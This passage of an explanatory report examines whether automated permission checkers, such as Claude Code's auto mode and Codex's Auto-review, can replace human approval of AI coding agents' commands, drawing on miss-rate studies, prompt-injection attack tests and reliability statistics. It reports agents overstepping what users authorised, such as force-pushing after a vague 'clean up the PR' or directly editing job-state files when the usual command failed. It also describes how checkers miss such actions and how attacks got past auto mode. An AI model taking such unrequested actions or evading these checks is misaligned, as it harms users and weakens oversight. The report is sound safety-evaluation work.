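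The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. With so few examples, the true miss rate is very uncertain. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier may be better or worse at catching the rest.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. An attentive user would be unlikely to make that mistake, because users know what they meant. People and the classifier make different mistakes here, so removing the person could let through dangerous actions that the person would have stopped.

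In OpenAI's tests from April 2026, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. If those users approved nearly everything they were shown, Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%, even though those refusals look like false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous cases for a safety test. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review refused seven. Even if all seven were dangerous, OpenAI would need more than 400,000 actions to collect 300 such cases.

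Synthetic cases can make up for a shortage of real ones, but the results depend on which cases the researchers include. Auto-review stopped 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories, but 90.2% when the researchers added other categories, such as deleting or tampering with data. They considered most of the additional misses too minor to matter. Auto-review also caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach in OpenAI's test, while auto mode caught 83% of a set of real actions. Because the two tests used different cases, these results don't show that Auto-review is better.

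### A comparison with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people would have done on the same commands, which neither company's spring tests had measured. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

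The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 12.1% of the commands that testers had approved, but only 4.2% of those they had blocked. Testers and auto mode therefore tended to miss the same commands, as radiologists and AI tools tended to miss the same cancers. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 100 commands instead of 110. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in 100 if every session were an independent test. The evidence could be weaker, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands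 the researchers used.

This overlap is also a reason for caution about the 52 cases from March, some of which were in the test because an employee had refused them. In the August study, auto mode missed 11.0% of all the commands, but it would have missed only 4.2% in a test limited to commands that people had caught.

If auto mode had been a backstop behind these testers, it would have faced 910 demands and missed 12.1% of them, close to its 11.0% miss rate when working alone. Its supervised record would have been a good guide to its autonomous performance, because the testers stopped so few commands before they reached auto mode.

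Adding a tester to auto mode raises the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. If the company had a reviewer as inattentive as these testers and a checker as good as auto mode, 200 hazardous proposals would lead to about 21 incidents a year, compared with 22 without the reviewer. In the original example, removing the reviewer raised the incident rate from one to 20 per million actions.

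### Would a better reviewer change the answer?

The reviewer in the original example missed only 5% of hazardous proposals. If auto mode missed 12.1% of what that reviewer let through, the company would have about 1.2 incidents a year, and removing the reviewer would again raise that to 22. The August study is therefore a good argument for replacing a reviewer who hardly reads the commands, but not for replacing one who reads them.

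Real users may behave more like the testers than like the attentive reviewer. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the complacency research described earlier makes the testers' poor performance less surprising. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little reason to worry about files in a test environment and may not have known which ones mattered.

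Human approvers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so tiredness doesn't explain most of their misses. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Plans probably need correcting more often, but the difference suggests people can still pay attention when a request seems worth reading.

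The commands may have been unusually easy for the classifier. A clearly dangerous command inserted into an ordinary session probably has little to do with the user's request, while auto mode's main weakness in March was with actions that seemed to follow from the request.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms. Auto mode does have a published false alarm rate, but it comes from the March version.

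Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This is useful evidence from people doing their own work, but users chose which mode to use, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, and six in each mode involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions are harmful, although the modes are equally safe.

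Both companies were assessing their own products, and both want their agents to work with fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the study, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation.

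Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The company's agent maintains its servers, so this advice applies to much of the agent's work.

### What outside researchers found

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on two sets of tasks in October. The first set had 682 legitimate requests that could easily lead an agent to do harm. With auto mode, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent needed no approval. In the second set, of 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that contained hidden harmful code. With auto mode, 62.7% ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when no approval was needed. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

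These benefits are much smaller than the 89% in Anthropic's study might suggest. One reason is that a command's text may not reveal its effects. A command to clear old build files might delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on the contents of a separate file. A classifier that receives only the command can't tell these cases apart, and neither could a user looking at the same prompt unless they knew the project or opened the file.

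Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container and then keeps or discards the results. When they replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, harmful outcomes fell to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and 6.9% on the second.

The figures for auto mode need some caution. Wu and colleagues were comparing it with their own system, and they ran its classifier on an OpenAI model instead of an Anthropic model. They ran each task only once, and the runs without approval used different agent software. They didn't test Auto-review, because most of the harm in these tasks would occur inside Codex's default sandbox, where nothing reaches the reviewer.

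*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier evaluation, used Anthropic's own models and 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job". The right target for each request was next to similar ones that the agent should leave alone. Auto mode allowed 115 of the agent's 142 unsafe actions, or 81%.

Of those 115 actions, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier on them. The classifier checked the other 64 and missed them. It checked 91 unsafe actions in total, so it missed 70% of them. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked (32%).

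The exemption for edits makes sense when a person will review them later and can undo them. In this test, some of the project's files recorded which jobs were running and what data was in storage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for changing these, it sometimes edited the files directly, and nobody reviewed those edits before they took effect. Like the car parts whose designers relied on a driver, the exemption relies on a person who isn't there when the agent runs unattended.

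The classifier was stricter when a request involved production systems or other high-impact targets, but not much more accurate. Auto mode's overall miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, while its false alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%.

Ji and colleagues say that their 81% shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. A company that gives its agent precise instructions should see fewer such cases. They also used a language model to judge which actions were unsafe, although a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

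Tests like these include only the actions an agent happened to propose. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests what a safeguard would allow if the agent proposed something unnecessary. In one task, the user wants the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The researchers check whether the safeguard would also let the agent redirect a different payment to a stranger.

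Auto mode allowed about 30% of unnecessary actions, weighted by the harm they could do, while four other safeguards allowed between 8% and 13%. Auto mode interfered little with legitimate work, reducing the share of tasks the agent completed by 3.4 percentage points. But Progent, one of the stricter safeguards, caused no reduction in its best configuration, so a safeguard doesn't have to be this permissive to be useful. However, the tasks involved banking, travel and office work, and Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for coding.

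### Results of attack tests

Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found that auto mode missed 12% of its synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it also introduced new misses, letting through about 2% of those the old one had caught.

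Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time when Anthropic's latest models ran with no approval step, so the models resisted nearly all of them on their own. The result is good evidence about Claude Code as a whole, but it provides very little evidence about how much auto mode contributes.

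The automated check's contribution is easier to see in Codex, where 19.0% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current rate may differ.

Later in August, a tester named Rehberger reported successful attacks on auto mode with Claude Opus 5. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that one attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of another succeeded in three of five and four of five. Five runs are too few to give a precise rate, but enough to show that the zero from Trajectory Labs doesn't apply to every attack. Attackers can also keep using whichever attack works, so an average over many scenarios may understate the risk.

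### Automated approval as the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, before Wu and colleagues or Sharma and colleagues had published. By November, it was the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's documentation. Organisations with special settings for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode. So do runs launched from a script, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it. As of May 2026, Codex users had to turn on Auto-review themselves.

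The current auto mode also differs slightly from the version Anthropic tested in March. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then but now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic's servers handle the review in many sessions. The new version may well be better, but under the strict rule for proven-in-use arguments it counts as a different component, so the March error rates don't apply to it.

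Anthropic's documentation still advises users not to rely on auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations. A company can follow this advice by leaving auto mode on and adding rules that always require a person's approval for certain commands, such as those that publish code. Reviewers would then see far fewer prompts than if they approved everything by hand, though the August study didn't test whether they would read them more carefully.

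## How much new evidence does the new role require?

Anthropic's March test of auto mode included 52 real overreaching actions, and the classifier missed nine of them (17%). Another 52 actions of the same kind would probably have given a different miss rate. A company that wants to use a checker without a human reviewer needs to know how much it can learn from a test of a given size, and whether the checker's record under human review justifies a smaller test.

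### A test without misses

The simplest result is that the checker misses nothing. Suppose its true miss rate is 1% and its misses are independent, so missing one dangerous command doesn't change the chance of missing the next. Its chance of stopping all of n dangerous commands is then 0.99ⁿ. For 100 commands that is 37%, so a clean run of 100 would be unsurprising. For 299 it is just under 5%.

After 299 clean demands, the company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, because a checker any worse than that would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. In general, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, q, is the solution of

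(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, q is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Miss rate to rule out | Clean demands needed | Time needed at 10 demands a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 years |
| 1% | 299 | 30 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 years |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 600 years |

The company's checker faced ten demands a year behind the reviewer, so it would have needed about 30 years without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%. The last row gives the miss rate the checker would need to keep the agent to one incident a year.

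The agent would make hazardous proposals much faster. At 2,000 a year, the checker would face 299 in about eight weeks. But if the checker misses 10% of them, the company will have had about 30 incidents by then.

A good checker can easily fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 299 demands without a miss. To pass nine times out of ten, a checker would need a miss rate of about 0.035%.

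The company could instead decide in advance to allow one miss, but it would then need 473 demands, or 628 if it allowed two. The same arithmetic applies to road tests. The figures in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* imply that a single fatal crash increases the distance a test fleet must cover by 58%.

### What 52 cases can establish

When a test does find misses, researchers usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true miss rate.

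For nine misses in 52, the interval is about 8% to 30%. For the company's agent, this means between 160 and 600 incidents a year.

More cases narrow the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many. The company would need about 1,400 cases to estimate a miss rate of 17% to within two percentage points. The interval accounts only for chance, so the true rate could be above 30% if the 52 actions were unusually easy to recognise.

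### Why service experience runs out

For very low failure rates, the amount of evidence required soon becomes impractical. Kalra and Paddock asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The human rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

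That only shows the rate is no worse than the human one. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" and asked why the fleet had only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. Strigini replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list exchange, that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before anyone allows that many cars onto the roads, which is a different problem from finding out afterwards whether they were safe enough.

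Jones's objection is stronger for AI agents than for cars, since a company can start thousands of copies of an agent in an afternoon. Car fleets are now large too, and Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the distance in the first calculation. But that calculation requires miles without deaths, and as Koopman (2025) pointed out in the same exchange, any software update or change in where the cars operate could invalidate the miles already driven.

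Aircraft software has even stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that, under their assumptions, someone with no prior opinion of a piece of software that has run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. A checker with one clean year would thus have a 50% chance of another, and it would need 19 clean years before the chance of a clean twentieth reached 95%. Claiming more than this requires good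 reasons for confidence besides the checker's clean record.

### Reweighting the old record

The old record is one possible source if the company adjusts it for the new operational profile. Suppose the company replays five years of rejected commands through its checker and obtains 1,000 old demands. Type A demands are slips, such as a mistyped option. Type B demands are well-formed commands that name the wrong server or folder. The company then tests the agent on an isolated copy of the servers and finds that the agent's demands have a different mix, including a type C that the engineers never produced, such as harmful steps inside a script.

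| Type | Old demands | Missed | Share of the agent's demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, slips | 800 | 16 (2%) | 30% |
| B, wrong targets | 200 | 40 (20%) | 50% |
| C, unseen | 0 | unknown | 20% |

As with the chat filter earlier, the company weights each type's miss rate by its share of demands:

old role: 80% × 2% + 20% × 20% = 5.6%

new role: 30% × 2% + 50% × 20% + 20% × (miss rate on C) = 10.6% + 20% × (miss rate on C)

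The miss rate on type C could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate is between 10.6% and 30.6%. At 2,000 hazardous proposals a year, that means about 210 to 610 incidents, compared with the 112 predicted from the old average.

If the checker stopped 59 type C commands without a miss, the company could put its miss rate on them below 5%, and the top of the range would fall to 11.6%. Nearly all the expected misses would then be wrong targets. The 20% figure for wrong targets has an interval of about 15% to 26%, which could move the overall rate by about three points in either direction.

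Reweighting assumes that the checker's miss rate within each type stays the same in the new role, which can easily be false. An engineer who picks the wrong server may have confused two similar names, while an agent may have taken a plausible name from an outdated document. Both are wrong targets, but the second could be harder for the checker to recognise. Narrower types would help, though each would contain fewer old demands.

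The new shares are also uncertain. If the company estimates them from a trial in which ten of 50 hazardous proposals are type C, the true share of type C could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%.

### A bound for the worst case

Reweighting produces an estimate, but safety engineers often want an upper bound on the probability of failure. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives one for systems that have passed every test but will face a different mix of demands in use. Bishop and Povyakalo had in mind nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor after any of several kinds of plant incident.

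Because the system missed nothing, its miss rates can't be high in classes of demand that it met often. At 95% confidence, the possible miss rates satisfy approximately

sum over all classes of (tests in the class × miss rate in the class) ≤ 3

The 3 works like a budget. A miss rate of 1% in a class with 300 tests uses all of it. In a class with six tests, it takes a miss rate of 50% to do the same. In the worst case, the whole budget goes to the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of demands in the new role, which gives

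upper bound = 3 × the largest value of (new share of demands ÷ number of tests)

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, but only six of the tests (0.2%) are in the rarest class. If the classes occur in the same proportions in use as in testing, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rare class instead makes up 10.2% of demands in use, their formula raises the bound to 5.1%, which makes the 3,000 tests equivalent to only about 59. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, so the formula is somewhat too cautious, but even the exact bound is 40 times the original. Another researcher's earlier formula would have given 0.2%, which is dangerously low.

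Extra tests solve much of the problem if the engineers run them on the right classes. With 300 more clean tests of the rare class, the bound falls to 0.22%. With 300 more in every class, it stays at 0.1% as long as no class's share grows by more than ten percentage points.

The method is useful even when a company knows little about the new mix. Suppose the company expects no type of command to make up more than half of the agent's demands, and it wants a bound of 1%. It then needs 3 × 50% ÷ 1% = 150 clean tests of each type, whatever the actual mix is.

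The bound assumes that the tests are independent, that someone detects every failure, that the miss rate within each class is the same in testing and in use, and that the list of classes is complete. In the command example, type C has no old demands, so no bound can be lower than type C's 20% share. The formula also covers only records without a miss. The company's checker missed 56 of the old demands, so the company would have to improve the checker and test it on new cases before using the formula.

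### Counting the old record as prior evidence

Some evidence doesn't fit into a table of demands, such as the checker's good record in a similar role or an outside expert's review of its rules. Bayesian inference can include such evidence in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible miss rate before the new test. The test results then update those probabilities. But hardly anybody can justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience can largely determine the answer.

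Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only the part of the prior they can defend. The method then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that part, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the same idea as updating every prior that fits the evidence and reporting the worst result. The more of the prior the assessor can specify, the closer the result is to that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

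Suppose the company can defend 90% confidence that the checker's miss rate in the new role is at most 0.1%. It wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 1%. In the worst case, the 90% all belongs to a miss rate of exactly 0.1%, and the remaining 10% belongs to a rate just above 1%, since that is the unacceptable rate most likely to survive a test. The odds that the checker is acceptable start at 9 to 1, and after n clean demands they are

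9 × (0.999 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes 83 clean demands. The number depends heavily on the starting confidence.

| Confidence beforehand that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |

In the top row, the company needs more demands than the 299 in the simple calculation. That calculation limits how often a bad checker would pass the test, while the Bayesian method gives the probability that this checker is good.

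An old record can save the company more than 200 tests, but only if it justifies 90% confidence about the new role. Ten demands with one miss fall far short of that. If the company chooses 90% because the checker has "worked for years", it has assumed most of what it wanted to prove. It also can't use the same old demands both to justify the prior and as part of the test. Strigini, who has worked on these methods for decades, says that strong claims remain hard to prove even with refinements that allow for a change in a system or its use.

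The reduction in new evidence is also fragile. If the checker misses even one demand, the calculation must allow that the entire 90% prior probability could have been on a checker that never misses, which the miss has ruled out. The calculation then provides no confidence, and the company would have to defend a more detailed prior.

### Synthetic demands

A company can write dangerous commands as tests instead of waiting for them to occur. This saves the most time when a system rarely receives inputs in real use but can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli assumed that the flight software received ten inputs a second and that testing took as long as real use. If the software instead received one input a day, and each test still took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to 16 months. The command checker received only ten demands a year in its supervised role.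 At one second per test, the company could run 2,995 synthetic demands in 50 minutes.

Nuclear engineers have relied on this approach. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The engineers knew which plant incidents the system had to handle, and the correct response was nearly always to shut down the reactor. A company testing a command checker has no list of the cases its checker must handle, and someone has to decide whether each synthetic command is dangerous.

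As computing gets cheaper, the number of tests stops being the main limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their argument about 20 years later and noted that engineers could by then simulate very extensive testing. The limit on confidence was instead whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method for judging each result. If the person labelling commands wrongly accepts one miss in 3,000 as correct, the results can look clean even though the safeguard missed a command.

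Synthetic demands may also differ from real ones. *Missing Rare Events* observes that a simulation saves engineers from waiting for rare events but doesn't identify which ones matter. Suppose one in ten of the agent's real demands is of a type missing from the synthetic set. A run of 2,995 synthetic demands without a miss would show a miss rate below 0.1% on the other nine-tenths, but the overall rate could still be about 10%.

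Auto mode's results show that a precise estimate isn't necessarily a relevant one. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks, with a narrow interval of about 4% to 7%, but that interval applies only to leaks like the ones Anthropic generated. The 52 real actions involve a different danger and give a much wider interval, so neither result can replace the other.

A company could check whether its synthetic commands resemble real ones by comparing the checker's miss rates on real and synthetic commands of the same type. If the checker misses 40 of 200 real commands with wrong targets (20%) but only 15 of 300 synthetic ones (5%), the synthetic ones are too easy. This comparison needs real examples, so synthetic tests are most useful for adding cases of a type that the company has already found in its logs or in a trial of the agent.

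Synthetic tests become less informative when they are reused. If the company fixes the checker after every miss and runs the same set again, the checker will eventually pass, but this shows only that it can handle those cases. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox, after insects that survive a pesticide used repeatedly. The company needs a second set of tests that the people improving the checker have never seen.

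### A thousand agents with one model

All these calculations are too optimistic when demands aren't independent, which is likely with AI agents. If a company runs 1,000 agents on one model, they will tend to make the same mistakes in the same situations. Suppose the agents produce 300 dangerous commands in a trial, and the checker stops them all. If the commands are really 30 different mistakes, each repeated ten times, and the checker always gives the same verdict on the same command, the trial contains only 30 independent demands, and the upper bound is 9.5% rather than 1%.

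Correlated mistakes can also cause harm in quicker succession. If one altered web page leads 1,000 agents to propose the same destructive command, a checker that misses it once will miss it 1,000 times, perhaps within a few minutes. If the same number of misses were spread over a year, the company could fix the checker after the first few. Koopman, Kane and Black make this point about fleets of self-driving cars, which share software defects and can encounter the same blizzard, holiday costumes or coordinated attack on the same day.

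A second checker doesn't remove the problem. If each checker misses 1% of demands and their misses are independent, both will miss only one demand in 10,000. But the company would need about 30,000 demands without a joint miss to confirm that figure directly. Butler and Finelli show how misleading a shorter test can be, using hypothetical software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often, engineers could test them for 100 years and would most likely never see a joint failure.

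Evidence from less reliable software gives good reason to doubt that failures are independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers obtained 27 separately written versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There is even less reason to expect independent failures from 1,000 copies of an agent, since the copies weren't written separately.

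The company can partly allow for this by counting larger units. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, note that a "demand" on a self-driving vehicle could be a whole trip. For an agent, it could be a whole task, so twelve dangerous commands from one bad plan would count once. If several agents make the same mistake on different tasks, the company can group those tasks too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) instead includes doubts about independence in a conservative Bayesian calculation. With either method, the company will usually need more varied tasks, because running more copies of the same agent on the same work adds very little evidence.

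## How can people step back while failures are still detected?

When the company removes its reviewer, it also loses the person most likely to notice the checker's misses. Its incident log then becomes harder to interpret, because

recorded incidents = misses × share of misses that somebody notices

Suppose the checker misses 100 hazardous commands in a year when people work closely with the agent, and they notice 90 of them. The next year, people no longer work closely with the agent, the checker misses 200, and they notice only 40. Recorded incidents fall from 90 to 40 even though the number of misses doubled. Some damage can also stay hidden for a long time. For example, nobody may notice that an archive was deleted until they need it for the next tax inspection.

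Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, use the term "undercutting defeater" for something that casts doubt on a claim without showing it to be false. If people have stopped looking for incidents, that is an undercutting defeater for any claim based on a falling incident count. To answer that doubt, the company has to measure misses in ways that don't depend on someone noticing them by chance.

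People also have to step back gradually. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, expect that for some time most autonomous vessels will switch between direct control and supervised autonomy, even within one voyage. They therefore recommend building up the safety evidence and widening the operating limits in increments.

### Silent running

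The company can start with silent running, in which the checker gives a verdict on each of the agent's commands and the reviewer decides without seeing that verdict. A silent safeguard usually cannot block anything. But this company's checker already stops a few commands that the reviewer misses, so it should keep blocking those, but only after both verdicts are in the log.

Silent running exposes nobody to extra risk, and the commands come from the agent instead of the engineers. But the agent makes only one hazardous proposal in every 5,000 actions, so the reviewer would have to read 1.5 million commands to collect 300 hazardous ones. At five seconds each, that would take about 2,100 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Most people would also read less carefully as they went on.

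The company should log the two verdicts separately and have a third person settle the disagreements. It can then count the hazardous commands that both caught, that only the reviewer caught and that only the checker caught. If the reviewer and the checker miss commands independently, those counts also give an estimate of the ones that neither caught:

missed by both = (reviewer only × checker only) ÷ caught by both

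If the reviewer alone caught 19 failures, the checker alone caught nine and both caught 171, the estimate is that both missed one. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many animals live in an area from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate can be far too low if the two tend to miss the same cases. In the breast cancer data described earlier, radiologists alone found 38 cancers, the AI alone found 66, and both found 205. The formula predicts that both missed about 12, but they missed 145.

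### Planted hazards and reversible work

Planting harmless commands can test a reviewer, and it becomes more useful once the reviewer has left. The company knows how many commands it planted, so it can calculate a miss rate every month without waiting for harm. Airport software similarly inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

The company can also let some planted commands past the checker to test whether anybody notices. If engineers, alarms and auditors together catch 20 out of 50, the incident log probably contains only about 40% of the real misses of that kind.

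The company can then end human review of the least dangerous work first, such as commands on test servers and edits to files that have backups. Suppose 99% of the agent's 10,000,000 actions a year are easy to undo. If the company stops reviewing those, about 270 commands a day are left, which one person could review.

A mistake is only reversible if somebody notices it in time, though. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and nobody notices a wrong edit until day 40, the damage is permanent. Checking reversible actions is also a different role from checking irreversible ones. A good record on a million file edits is very little evidence of how a checker would handle the deletion of a customer database, so the company needs separate evidence before people stop reviewing deletions.

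### Auditing ten million actions

After the reviewer leaves, the company can have somebody audit a sample of the actions that the checker passed. If the checker passes roughly 10 million actions in a year and 200 of them are hazardous commands, a random audit of 10,000 would include an average of 0.2 hazardous commands, so it would probably find none.

If the auditor picks the actions at random, they will find 0.2 misses on average and have an 82% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, finding none would only rule out a total of more than about 3,000 misses, which is 15 times the actual number.

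The auditor will do much better with a score that ranks actions by risk. If 90% of the misses are among the 10,000 riskiest actions, auditing those finds 180 of the 200. The audit is also easier to do well, because people are better at spotting things that turn up fairly often, and one in 56 of these actions is a miss instead of one in 50,000.

The result in this example depends almost entirely on the 90% figure, which the company can't just assume. The checker has already classified these 200 commands as safe, so a risk score based on the same information would probably rate them as safe too. A better score would use what happened after each command ran, such as how many files disappeared or whether the command affected a system outside the agent's task. The auditor can know these things, but the checker couldn't have known them when it made its decision.

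The company can use planted commands to measure how well the score captures misses. If it lets 100 of them through and 90 end up among the 10,000 riskiest actions, the score probably captures about 90% of similar misses. If those 10,000 actions also contain 180 real misses, the company can estimate the total as 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200. With only 100 planted commands, the total could reasonably be anywhere from 190 to 220. Without them, an auditor who found 20 misses among the riskiest actions couldn't tell whether those were all of the checker's misses or whether another 180 had received lower scores.

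A random sample of actions is still worth reviewing alongside the riskiest ones, because it can reveal a large problem that the score misses. If the agent starts making a harmful change in one of every 1,000 actions, and the score doesn't account for that change, an audit of 10,000 random actions would find about ten cases.

### When should review come back?

The company should decide in advance what would make it restore human review, because after an incident somebody can usually find a reason why it won't happen again.

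Suppose the company plants 100 hazardous commands a month, and the checker normally misses ten. The company could restore human review whenever the checker misses 16 or more. That would happen in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years, if the miss rate were still 10%, and in 87% of months if it had doubled to 20%.

Other sensible triggers include any serious harm, a new type of command that the tests didn't cover, and an audit that falls behind schedule. An unfinished audit finds fewer misses, which would otherwise look like an improvement. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after repeated refusals, but refusals are commands the classifier caught. A classifier that starts missing more will refuse fewer commands, so the company also needs triggers based on misses.

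Someone also has to be available to review the agent's actions. The agent takes about 27,000 actions a day, far more than a returning reviewer could read, so the trigger has to slow or pause the agent. A reviewer who has spent two years on other work may no longer know the servers well enough to recognise a dangerous command.

The company needs to repeat the tests whenever the agent or the checker changes. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for system changes separates the claim that a change is adequate from the claim that engineers implemented and deployed it correctly. The company can run a new version of the checker silently beside the old one and examine only the commands on which they disagree. If they disagree on 500 out of a million, a person can read all 500 in a day. A new version of the agent needs a fresh trial. Replaying old commands isn't enough, because the new agent may make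 mistakes that the old one never did.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a staged withdrawal of human supervision from medical prescribing. In a one-year pilot that ends in October 2027, an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. The state started with fairly low-stakes work. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne.

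For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample.

Accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the last stage as a weekly review of a sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, reports that the sample is 10% of each month's prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. It adds that two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage. To move to the next stage, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state.

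The Utah Department of Commerce describes stricter thresholds for Legion, another company whose AI renews prescriptions. A physician reviews the first 250 requests in advance, and the rate of agreement with the AI's decisions must exceed 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the rate must exceed 99%.

The table shows what these numbers could establish if the physicians found no errors at all.

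| Reviewed cases | Error rate that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|
| Nolla, first 100 patients | above 3% |
| Nolla, 500 patients in the second stage | above 0.6% |
| Legion, first 250 requests | above 1.2% |
| Legion, first 1,250 requests | above 0.24% |

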